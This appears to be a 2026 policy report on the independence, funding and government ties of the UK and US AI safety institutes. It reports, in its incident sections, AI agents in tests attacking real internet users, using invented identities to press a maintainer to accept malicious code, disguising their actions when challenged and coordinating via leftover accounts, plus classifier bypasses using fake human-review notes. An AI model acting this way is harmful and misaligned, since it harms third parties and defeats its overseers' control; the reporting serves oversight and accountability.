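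The July accident was awkward for everyone involved. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI had documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, so its decisions contributed to the accident. It discovered the problem on 28 July, when its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the sender. AISI published an account a week later, although it could expect criticism for its part in the accident.

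The September finding on GPT-6 Astra concerned only one partner. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test run before the model's release, in which other models simulated the whole environment so that nothing real could be harmed. GPT-6 Astra was asked only to complete a cyber test, but it created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects, which other software would then have used. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports the rate. AISI had switched off the model's cyber classifiers, so the figure measures what the model attempts rather than what an ordinary user would encounter.

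AISI published this on 28 September, four days after news broke that the White House had asked for models to be withheld from the institute. If fear of losing access had been controlling AISI, it would have had good reason to keep quiet then. OpenAI doesn't seem to have punished it for publishing. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed on 1 December, and AISI had again run the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which it could hardly have done without OpenAI's help.

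All of these findings concern how models behave, and none is about a company breaking a promise or misleading the public about its safeguards. An accusation of that kind would strain the relationship more. A developer can tolerate a report that its model hacks too eagerly, and may even benefit a little if customers take it as a sign of ability. AISI has shown that it is willing to criticise its partners' products, but there is less evidence about whether it would criticise their conduct.

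### People who move between the two sides

AISI needs people who have worked at developers, because few others know how the most advanced models are built. Its recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind bring that knowledge, and perhaps friendships and old loyalties. Staff who might later join a developer have a reason not to offend it, and many of AISI's researchers could earn more by moving, given the lower salaries that Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many former institute staff now work for the developers they tested.

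In the United States, CAISI lost its director, Collin Burns, within days in April 2026, possibly because of his ties to a developer. Burns had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder version from her sources, that the Commerce Department chose Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process. Neither account establishes whether officials feared a conflict of interest or objected to Anthropic in particular. A strict ban on former company staff would protect an institute's independence, but it would also exclude many of the people best able to do the work.

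British politicians have also objected to people moving from government to AI developers. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what would stop Anthropic from learning commercially valuable information through him. Clifford's agency is separate from AISI, and Sunak, who also went to Anthropic, had left office by then. These cases show that Anthropic values people who know the government well, but they are not evidence about the judgement of the people who test its models.

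### Results that outsiders cannot count

The AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledged in December 2025 that for its first two years it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The Trends Report it published that month contained only a selection of combined results. The titles and summaries of AISI's blog posts up to the end of 2025 name only five of the developers' models as subjects of its evaluations. Those from the first ten months of 2026 name seven, so the institute has become more open. Some other results appear in the companies' system cards, where the company decides what to include.

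There is good reason to keep some results secret, since a published jailbreak helps attackers until the company fixes it. In work for the international network, the Canadian institute sensibly argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their purpose and methods, and withhold only sensitive details such as dangerous test questions and jailbreak techniques. AISI could follow this rule and still publish how many serious problems it found at each company and how many remained unfixed.

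The American institute, CAISI, has stopped publishing altogether. On 26 June 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings on advanced models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics in the story worried that the government might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to industry, while others thought a closer tie might bring it more money and prominence. If the order came from the White House for its own reasons, this is political control rather than capture, though the public learns equally little. The public could at least see that the reports had stopped.

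### Why selective silence would leave no trace

An institute that withheld only some of its findings would be much harder to catch. Suppose a tester values publishing a critical finding at 1 and its future access to the company's models at 10. These numbers are invented, but it is realistic to value access more, because a tester that loses access also loses all the findings it would have made later. The tester publishes if the chance of losing access is below 10%, since the expected loss is then less than the value of publishing.

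If the chance is 5 per cent, the expected loss is 0.5 and the tester publishes. If the chance is 15 per cent, the expected loss is 1.5 and the tester stays silent. The decision changes at 10 per cent, so a tester that cares a great deal about access will withhold a true and useful finding over a fairly small risk of losing it. Real officials wouldn't do this sum, but they might feel that the evidence needs more work, or that a private word with the company would achieve more.

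More embarrassing findings may be more important to publish, but they also make the company angrier. Suppose a tester values its access to the company's models at 10. Publishing a mild criticism is worth 0.5 and carries a 1 per cent chance of losing access, an expected loss of 0.1, so the tester publishes it. Publishing a grave one is worth 2 but carries a 25 per cent chance of losing access, an expected loss of 2.5, so the tester withholds it. Outsiders would see regular criticism and might conclude that the tester wasn't worried about losing access.

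This silence would leave no trace. The company makes no threats and never cuts off access, so there is no email to leak or punishment to point to. Suppose two testers each examine ten models. One finds two serious problems and publishes both, while the other finds five and publishes two, so both public records show two serious problems in ten models.

The tester's belief about the risk of losing access matters more than the risk itself, and recent events may have pushed that belief in both directions. OpenAI's continued cooperation after the GPT-6 Astra finding should have reassured AISI that it can criticise a partner and keep its access. The White House's request showed that access can disappear for reasons unrelated to anything AISI publishes, which could make a tester more willing to publish. If there is a 40 per cent chance that access will end anyway, future access is worth only 6.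 A 15 per cent risk of losing it by publishing is then an expected loss of 0.9, so the tester who kept quiet before would now publish.

AISI's published criticisms show that it thought the risk of retaliation was low enough to make them, but they can't show how many findings it held back. Medicine had the same problem with unfavourable drug trials. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients, so outsiders can count the trials whose results were never reported. Outsiders could count unpublished model tests in the same way if institutes publicly registered every test they began and later recorded whether they published the results.

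## Who pays for the testing and who benefits

When government testers spend weeks or months on one company's safeguards, taxpayers pay for the testers' salaries and much of their computing, while the company pays for its own staff time and for giving the testers access to its models. AISI, CAISI and the developers don't publish what one of these engagements costs, so any estimate has to start from the institutes' budgets.

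### What the two sides spend

AISI says it receives £66 million per financial year, compared with CAISI's $10 million. The 2025 Spending Review gave AISI £240 million of the £2 billion for AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reports that the £2 billion covers the four years from 2026-27 to 2029-30, so AISI's share averages £60 million a year. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify the period. If AISI spent the extra money evenly until March 2030, its annual budget would rise by about half.

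AISI's £66 million comes to less than £660,000 for each of its more than 100 technical staff, and it also has to cover grants, policy staff and overheads. AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, which other budgets probably pay for.

Computing is likely to make up a growing share of testing costs. AISI and Irregular, a private firm that tests AI models for security, found that evaluators need to let recent models process large amounts of text, which takes a lot of computing, to see what they can do in cyber-attacks. AISI has since released optstop, a free tool that ends a test once the result is precise enough.

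OpenAI described "bespoke work" by its staff to let AISI customise the systems it was testing and to keep them secure. The company also took part in weekly meetings, provided special configurations and made the repairs. But a company would bear most of these costs with a commercial tester too, so they are weak evidence of whether free government testing saves it money.

### An example with assumed figures

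Suppose AISI assigns six testers to one company's safeguards for 14 weeks, and each tester costs £150,000 a year. Their combined 1.6 years of work would cost about £242,000. If the company bought the same 420 working days from a commercial firm at £2,000 a day, it would pay £840,000. All of these figures are assumptions.

The company saves the full £840,000 only if it would otherwise have bought all of the work, so the whole sum may not be a subsidy.

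| What the assumed engagement is worth, by different measures | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost to taxpayers, counting only the testers | £242,000 |
| Cost to taxpayers, at AISI's whole budget per technical employee | Up to £1.07 million |
| Company's saving if it would have bought all the work | £840,000 |
| Company's saving if it would have bought half | £420,000 |
| Company's saving if it would have bought none | £0 |

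If only the cost of the testers is counted, the company saves more than taxpayers spend if it would otherwise have bought more than about 29 per cent of the work. If it would have bought none, it still gets the fixes, but it evidently didn't think they were worth the commercial price. Taxpayers may still have good reason to pay then, because the company leaves out harm to people who aren't its customers.

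The cost to taxpayers is probably between the figures in the first two rows. The first leaves out computing and management, and the second includes grants and research unrelated to the engagement. If the cost is near the upper end, AISI would be more expensive than the commercial firm.

How much testing a company would have bought in AISI's place is harder to estimate. OpenAI paid 19 contractors to attack GPT-5, and they worked about 380 hours in total, or roughly 48 working days. That is about a ninth of the assumed engagement. The company also ran other tests, so this figure is only a rough guide.

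Prices for comparable work are hard to find because commercial testers usually negotiate them privately. Some of the institutes' work may not be sold commercially. For example, few private firms can employ people with access to classified information on nuclear weapons, so a commercial day rate would understate the value of the institutes' help in that area.

Bug bounties are another private alternative, in which the company pays only for reports it accepts. They still take staff time. AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of "significant overheads" in sorting and managing the reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

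### Who gains

The company gains first, because it learns about its weaknesses before anyone else does. Anthropic wrote that the two institutes' work had "materially improved the security of our systems", and it also credits them with advice on what evidence it needs for its safety claims, how to monitor a model after release and how to respond quickly to problems. The company can also tell customers that government experts attacked its safeguards, which is worth more at a launch than the same statement from a contractor it paid. Customers may take this to mean that the system is safe, although AISI doesn't declare any system safe.

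Users gain most when the flaw could have hurt them directly, as with the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that would have let an attacker impersonate them on other websites. They gain less from stronger safeguards against biological weapons, and some users have questions wrongly blocked. Those safeguards benefit the potential victims of an attack, who may live anywhere and may never use the product. Britain therefore pays for repairs to American products, and those repairs protect people in many countries.

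Rival firms benefit if they learn what the testers found. Anthropic disclosed that government testers had got past its early classifiers by adding notes that falsely claimed a human had reviewed the material. Another attack split harmful text into fragments that looked harmless. Any developer that uses classifiers can now check its own for both weaknesses without paying to discover them. Rivals may also benefit from the testers' experience when the same testers later attack their products.

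Governments gain knowledge from the testing, but the American and British governments describe its use differently. NIST wrote that CAISI's scientists protect American AI innovations and have "assisted American AI developers". The UK government wrote that AISI's findings inform its dealings with companies, national security partners and other countries.

The AI Security Institute says its safeguard work has a "twofold" purpose of informing governments about AI's risks and making developers' systems more secure. Taxpayers could fund the first and developers the second, but any division of the bill would be somewhat arbitrary, because officials usually learn how a safeguard fails from the same attack that reveals what the company needs to fix.

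### Company money in the Alignment Project

AI companies already fund some of AISI's programmes. In July 2025 AISI set up the Alignment Project to pay outside researchers to study alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend and keeping them under human control). It started with more than £15 million from backers that included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and several others joined, and the total rose by £12 million to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

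OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The UK government announced that figure but not Microsoft's. If the £12 million includes all of Microsoft's contribution, Microsoft gave at most about £6.4 million, the amount left after OpenAI's share, which also includes money from other new backers.

AISI runs the selection. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, scored them on criteria such as relevance and feasibility, and shortlisted 101. AISI staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects got between £50,000 and £1 million each. In its announcement, AISI doesn't name the reviewers or board members, or explain what happens if one of them has ties to a funder.

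OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that OpenAI's money doesn't influence which projects are selected and only lets more already vetted projects go ahead. Renaissance Philanthropy, another of the project's backers, helps to administer the grant. OpenAI's account is believable for this round because AISI already had a large pool of reviewed proposals when the money arrived. One of the grants also went to LawZero, the non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is designing a system meant to have as little agency as possible. OpenAI sells agents, so a fund under its influence would have been unlikely to back that project.

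A donor would be more likely to influence a later round, when AISI would be choosing topics while hoping for another donation. AISI had planned to open that round in summer 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

The money goes to universities and non-profits, not to AISI's testers. But OpenAI's gift equals about 8 per cent of AISI's annual budget and makes one of AISI's public achievements partly dependent on a company whose models AISI tests. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo, warned in Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) that Britain could become too dependent on foreign technology firms. He was mainly talking about who owns data infrastructure, and his company competes with some of those firms.

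Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, doubts that spending on safety can keep pace with the industry's growth. OpenAI and Anthropic are giving more in kind to another public body, the planned AI Biosecurity Lab, in the form of credits worth up to £200 million to use their models. The government has promised the lab £100 million. The credits cost the companies less than their face value, since the companies pay only for the computing the lab uses. The credits also give the lab a reason to build its work around the two companies' models.

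### A test that went wrong

Testing can also harm people who never agreed to it. In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having AI agents try to break into them and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Nine of these were in the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was in the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

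In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent files directly to people, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment.

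One agent left public notes on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but acknowledged that several cases were near misses in which avoiding harm depended on people being alert. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had no monitoring designed to watch the tests live. It admitted that it hadn't reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the task also led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed which simulated networks the agents could attack and put several systems off limits, but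 didn't explain what the agents could do on the internet.

AISI stopped the related tests within an hour of the alert and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. It didn't resume most of its testing for about nine weeks, while taxpayers kept paying the testers and the government went without the results. GitHub's staff had to help remove what the agents left behind and notify GitHub's users, and project maintainers spent time dealing with an attacker that a public body had launched.

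Hiring a private tester wouldn't have avoided the risk. On 29 July Irregular, a private tester, told OpenAI about an accident in its tests. A fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a configuration error had connected the test to the internet, so a model broke into the real site. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers have it. Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests. The company resumed external cyber testing only after adding controls that can block an escape attempt, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

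It is less clear who was held accountable for AISI's accident. The institute published a detailed post and a technical report, but CyberScoop noted that the post was unsigned. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after discovering the problem and a day before both organisations published their posts. Neither post mentions compensation for the people affected.

AISI planned an independent review by METR, and in October published its own study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. METR has the right expertise, but it also depends on Anthropic for access to models. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, warned after the accident that detecting problems afterwards "will not be enough". He was speaking about AI in general, but AISI had relied on this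 kind of detection.

The October Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, according to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026). If the unit works as planned, taxpayers will be paying both to test dangerous agents and to respond when such agents escape their controls.

### Whether companies should pay

The case for charging developers is that they profit from their models, so making those models safe is part of the cost of doing business. Nuclear plant operators already pay fees to their regulator. AI developers could also afford to pay. Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the House of Lords that the leading global companies are spending about £500 billion on AI this year, Computer Weekly reports. That is more than 7,000 times AISI's annual budget.

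But fees would give AISI a financial reason to keep its customers happy. Ten engagements a year at the assumed commercial price would bring in £8.4 million, about 13 per cent of its current budget. A company that disliked a report could then withdraw money as well as access, and managers would know that jobs depended on the next contract. Donations create some of the same pressure, perhaps more, since a donor can stop giving at any time without losing a service. This objection to fees therefore also applies to the Alignment Project's funding.

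AISI could also lose its access if it charged fees. A minister told the Lords that developers respect the institute and "that is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief. As long as access is voluntary, a company can refuse both the fee and the testing. Charging would at least show how much the companies value the work. But if they refused to pay, the government would lose the view of their models that AISI was founded largely to provide.

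A levy would avoid most of these problems. Parliament could charge every large developer that sells in Britain, whether or not AISI tests its models, and put the money into general government funds. A company couldn't then reduce its bill by refusing access, or punish a critical report by withholding payment. Ministers would still set AISI's budget. The levy would need a new law, and developers would probably ask for some influence over the testing in return.

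The case for public funding depends on whether the lessons from a test reach other developers. Suppose a test costs the public £242,000 and produces a lesson worth £100,000 to each of five developers. No single developer would pay for the test, although together they would gain £500,000. Public money solves that problem if all five learn the lesson. If only the tested company learns it, taxpayers have spent £242,000 for a £100,000 benefit to one firm, and the protection of third parties and the officials' new knowledge would have to make up the difference.

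Companies have reasons to keep the lessons private. Describing a weakness can help attackers, and a developer that opens its systems to testers may resent seeing its rivals benefit. But Anthropic's disclosures show that a company can describe a type of attack without publishing instructions for carrying it out.

AISI could therefore offer free testing on the condition that it may publish a general description of each serious weakness within, say, six months of the fix. A company that wanted everything kept confidential could pay the full cost, with the fee going to the Treasury so that AISI would not gain from it. Some American research agreements already let a public laboratory earn royalties when a company profits from their joint work, so asking for something in return would not be new. The choice would matter more than the fee itself, because most companies would probably let AISI publish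 rather than pay £840,000 for confidentiality.

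## UK memoranda that combine security research with investment and government use of AI

In 2025, DSIT signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each memorandum combined AISI's security research with plans for investment and for using the company's AI in public services. The texts are public. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave money to the Alignment Project.

### What the companies promised

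Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February. It was mainly about using AI to help people find government information and services online. The government and Anthropic also agreed to continue their research through AISI and to reduce AI's risks "to enable the significant AI opportunities", so they presented security work partly as a way to get more people using AI.

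DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July and was broader. DSIT and OpenAI would look for uses of AI throughout government, possibly including justice, defence and education, and might jointly develop "safeguards that protect the public". DSIT, which then housed AISI, was therefore open to helping build the kind of safeguards that AISI tests by attacking them.

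Google DeepMind made the firmest promise on security in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published in December alongside its research agreement with AISI. The company offered AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and information about signs that AI progress is accelerating.

| | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
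|---|---|---|---|
| Security research with AISI | Continue research on capabilities and risks | Possible programme for sharing technical information; possible joint work on safeguards | Priority access to models; information on AI progress; joint research |
| Investment and infrastructure | Explore ways to secure the supply chain for advanced AI; support startups | Explore joining AI Growth Zones, where the government wants data centres built | Support automated laboratories; give British scientists priority access to research tools |
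| Public services | Improve online access to government services | Find uses throughout government | Explore a "Gemini for Government" offer; seek to adapt Gemini to England's school curriculum |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |
| Conflict-of-interest clause | None | None | Covers future procurement only |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised in its memorandum to let AISI test models before release. Anthropic therefore didn't breach its published memorandum when it left AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, though it may have promised more in a separate, unpublished agreement. Google DeepMind did promise "priority" access, but the partners didn't define the term, which could mean access before release or only access ahead of other outsiders.

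### The general terms

All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. Google DeepMind's runs for 36 months from the last signature, until about December 2028. The other two have no end date.

The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI each state that the agreement "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions", which presumably means that DSIT can still buy from any supplier. The Google DeepMind memorandum is clearer. It states that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any competition, that DSIT intends to follow procurement law, and that neither side intends to do anything that could create an organisational conflict of interest in a future purchase.

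In principle, these terms protect rival bidders. If Google's engineers helped a department write the specification for a contract and Google then bid for it, rivals could point to the conflict-of-interest clause. It would be harder for them to object to what Google learns while helping the department. A company that has spent a year helping civil servants with their problems will probably write a better bid, even if officials score it fairly.

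The conflict-of-interest clause doesn't cover testing. If a department bought Gemini and AISI then found a serious flaw in it, the government would have a reason to play down its own institute's finding. None of the memoranda guarantees that AISI could publish the finding in that situation, or separates the officials who buy a company's products from those who test them.

DSIT can be much more specific without making an agreement binding. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Cisco on AI opportunities* (2026), Cisco planned work experience for 7,000 students and at least 60 student placements over four years. A joint committee reviews part of the work every quarter. When an MP asked in March 2026 whether DSIT had agreed measurable deliverables with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Narayan, then a junior minister, named none. He pointed to the published texts and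 gave examples of work in progress, such as a collaboration between OpenAI and the Ministry of Justice, according to Parallel Parliament.

A target for security testing would be harder to set than one for student placements, because counting the flaws found would reward trivial findings. But Google DeepMind could have promised AISI a minimum number of weeks' access before each release, and DSIT could have reported each year whether AISI got it.

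### The GOV.UK assistant

The clearest product to follow a memorandum is an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. On 25 March 2025, less than six weeks after Kyle and Amodei signed, DSIT's *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025) invited companies to discuss the idea. DSIT wanted companies with their own large language models, and told consultancies and integration firms that the early stage wasn't relevant to them unless they joined another bidder. It had already explored the technology through "two-way partnerships with AI vendors". It didn't name the vendors, but Anthropic was probably one, since its memorandum covered the same subject.

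The formal competition opened on 18 August with DSIT's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025). The competition was open to any bidder, closed after 25 days, and had an estimated value of £0. In *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025), techUK, the technology industry's trade body, described a free 12-month pilot with a "clear pathway to production deployment". techUK acknowledged that unpaid work would limit who could take part, and told smaller firms to expect paid contracts for supporting work.

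*DSIT collaborates with Meta and Anthropic to modernise government services* (Dunton, 2026) reported in January 2026 that DSIT had chosen Anthropic for the assistant. The assistant would start by helping people look for work, and using it would be optional. Dunton also reported that Meta was paying $1 million for a group of AI specialists to build tools for public services, so companies also help the government outside the three memoranda.

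Anthropic called the assistant "one of the first major outcomes" of its work with DSIT since the memorandum. That description is awkward for an open competition, because rivals could fairly ask how much the earlier work helped Anthropic's bid. But OpenAI also had a memorandum by the time bidding opened, and the government already had a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology that gave small businesses advice from GOV.UK. Anthropic may have made the best offer. Neither its announcement nor Dunton's report gives the number of bidders or DSIT's reasons for choosing Anthropic.

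Although the pilot was free, it could make it harder for the government to change suppliers later. DSIT planned to expand the service nationally in 2026-27 if the pilot proved its value, and by then the assistant would be running on Claude and connected to government systems. Anthropic said that its engineers would work alongside civil servants so that the government could maintain the system independently. That would reduce the government's dependence on Anthropic, but replacing the model would still mean retesting the whole service, which would give Anthropic an advantage over other bidders.

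In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that its work with AISI informs how it deploys Claude in the public sector. This does not show that AISI has endorsed the assistant, because AISI's work on weapons and hacking is different from testing whether the assistant gives people who have lost their jobs the correct benefit rules. By early December 2026, neither the government nor Anthropic appeared to have published results from the pilot.

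### Investment before and after the memoranda

The largest investment pledges came with a trade agreement, the UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal of September 2025. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, puts the combined pledges of Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies at £31 billion, mostly for AI infrastructure. Google pledged £5 billion three months before Google DeepMind signed its memorandum, so the memorandum can't have prompted the pledge, though the negotiations may have overlapped.

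In the memorandum, Google DeepMind committed to supporting the Tech Prosperity Deal, which also covers joint AI research and common standards. Kirkwood writes that talks on the deal restarted in February 2026, but that the US and UK governments still disagreed about Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. The memorandum therefore contains both the company's security commitments to AISI and its support for a trade deal over which Washington is pressing Britain to change its laws.

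When OpenAI signed its memorandum in July 2025, it had more than 100 staff in London and said it intended to grow there. By March 2026, Narayan was telling Parliament that London would become OpenAI's largest research hub outside the United States, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). OpenAI might have expanded in London without the memorandum, since it opened its first office there in 2023.

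Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported in April 2026 that DSIT had drawn up proposals to persuade Anthropic to expand its London office and perhaps list its shares in Britain as well as the United States. British officials saw an opportunity in Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* valued the company at $380 billion. Officials planned to present the proposals to Amodei when he visited in late May.

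AISI was testing Anthropic's first Mythos model at about the same time, so DSIT was courting the company while its own institute assessed the company's most dangerous product. AISI publicly warned about the model's hacking ability, which hardly suggests that DSIT told it to be gentle, but a report that Anthropic's safeguards were careless would have been a better test of AISI's independence.

Google DeepMind has also joined OpenAI and Anthropic in backing the planned AI Biosecurity Lab, according to *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab* (Koopman, 2026).

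### New memoranda in 2026

DSIT doesn't appear to have renewed or replaced any of the three memoranda in 2026, but it signed others with Cisco, Synthesia and ElevenLabs, which it published on 8 June. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Synthesia on AI opportunities* (2026) covers AI skills and growth. Its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026) follows the pattern of the 2025 memoranda. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, will help make public services more accessible, keep investing in its British operations, and continue research with AISI on whether people can recognise AI-generated voices.

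This research raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A finding that people can't tell artificial voices from real ones would help ElevenLabs promote its product, but it would also mean that fraudsters could use such voices to deceive people over the phone. AISI has good reason to do the study, and the company can supply the voices, but AISI should control the design and publish whatever it finds.

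### One department with three roles

Until July 2026, DSIT sought investment from AI companies, promoted and used their products, and housed AISI, the institute that tested their models. This could affect the testing even if nobody gave an improper order. If AISI found a serious flaw in a company's model a week before the company announced a new British research centre, ministers would rather not have both stories in the news at once. An official might suggest another round of checks, and AISI's managers, who depend on ministers for their budget, might agree that the checks were sensible.

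Combining security research with government use of a company's AI is most useful before officials choose a product, when they want to know about every weakness, so strict testing helps them. It is most awkward once the product is in use, because a critical report also reflects badly on the officials who chose it.

Critics have mostly objected to the government's general closeness to the companies. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reported that Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government think tank, listed being beholden to American technology companies among DSIT's failings. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggested that officials who depend on OpenAI's tools may be more inclined to favour the company when making policy. This is plausible, but the article gave no example.

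Chi Onwurah's complaint about Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic had more effect. Clifford designed much of the government's AI strategy, including the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the memoranda with OpenAI and Google DeepMind are meant to help deliver. Onwurah wrote to Narayan on 4 September 2026, and three days later Clifford resigned as chair of ARIA, the public research agency (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). He said he didn't want the new job to become a distraction. Anthropic had said he would take no part in ARIA business involving the company, under an arrangement with the business department. In a follow-up letter published by the UK Parliament, Onwurah asked for the details. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that she also wanted to see the government's conflict-of-interest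 assessments.

The government's main answer is that its aims depend on each other. In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a statement made the month he signed the memorandum with Anthropic, Kyle argued that AI couldn't bring growth unless Britain dealt with its risks. A department that buys AI without testing it would be worse than one that does both, but his argument only justifies having both functions somewhere in government. They could be in different departments, as many countries eventually arranged for nuclear power. On procurement, Narayan told MPs that DSIT had a commercial strategy to give British companies fair access to government contracts.

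Burnham's break-up of DSIT separated some of the roles. The Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, went to the culture department, and support for business and innovation went to the business department. But AISI and the new AI Taskforce both went to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The taskforce's job is to increase growth and the use of AI in public services, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Narayan, who leads the taskforce, still has roles in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, and Onwurah addressed her September letter to him at both, according to the House of Commons.

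AISI also benefits from being close to ministers. Narayan reportedly helped it regain access to American models in October, and the prime minister read its directors' warning to senior MPs in November. A more independent body might have published more freely but had less influence with ministers.

### Evidence that would show softer testing

There appears to be no published evidence that the memoranda changed an AISI finding. Freeguard and Onwurah criticised the government's dealings with companies but did not accuse AISI of softening any test. In 2026, AISI published unwelcome results about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models after both companies had signed memoranda, and while Anthropic was supposed to be building the GOV.UK assistant. That makes wholesale suppression unlikely, but AISI could still have delayed or toned down a few reports.

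The best evidence would be successive drafts of the same report. If AISI's technical staff wrote that a safeguard "failed" and the published version called it "improving", with an email from a minister's office in between, there would be little doubt that the office had influenced the wording. A parliamentary committee could ask to see the drafts in private, which would keep any dangerous details from the public.

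Dates would also help. It would be suspicious if AISI took, say, three weeks to publish good results and three months to publish bad ones, though bad results often need more checking and companies need time to fix flaws. A delay would be harder to excuse if the company had already fixed the flaw and the report came out just after an investment announcement.

Researchers could also compare AISI's findings with those of independent testers. Suppose outside groups find serious problems about equally often in models from companies with and without memoranda, but AISI reports far fewer in models from companies that have them. That would be suspicious, because AISI has better access to those models and should find more problems in them. The shortfall might have an innocent explanation, such as AISI withholding flaws until the companies fix them, so a fair comparison would exclude recent tests.

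The public can't make these comparisons because it doesn't know which models AISI has tested or when. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government doesn't give "a running commentary" on the models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament. He might have had security reasons for not discussing a test in progress, but those reasons would rarely apply to a list of completed tests published a year later.

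## US cooperative research agreements between federal laboratories and companies

DSIT's memoranda are statements of intent without legal force. The United States has a more formal instrument, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which lets a federal laboratory and a company do research together on terms partly set by Congress. NIST uses CRADAs for some of its AI work. Medical researchers have used them since the 1980s, and one agreement, for the cancer drug Taxol, led to a well-documented dispute about whether the public got a fair return.

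### What the law allows

Before 1980 the US government generally kept ownership of inventions from research it paid for, which gave universities little reason to look for uses for them. Many people thought too few of these inventions reached the public. That year Congress passed the Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act, which encouraged federal agencies to license their inventions to American business. The Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 amended it and authorised cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs).

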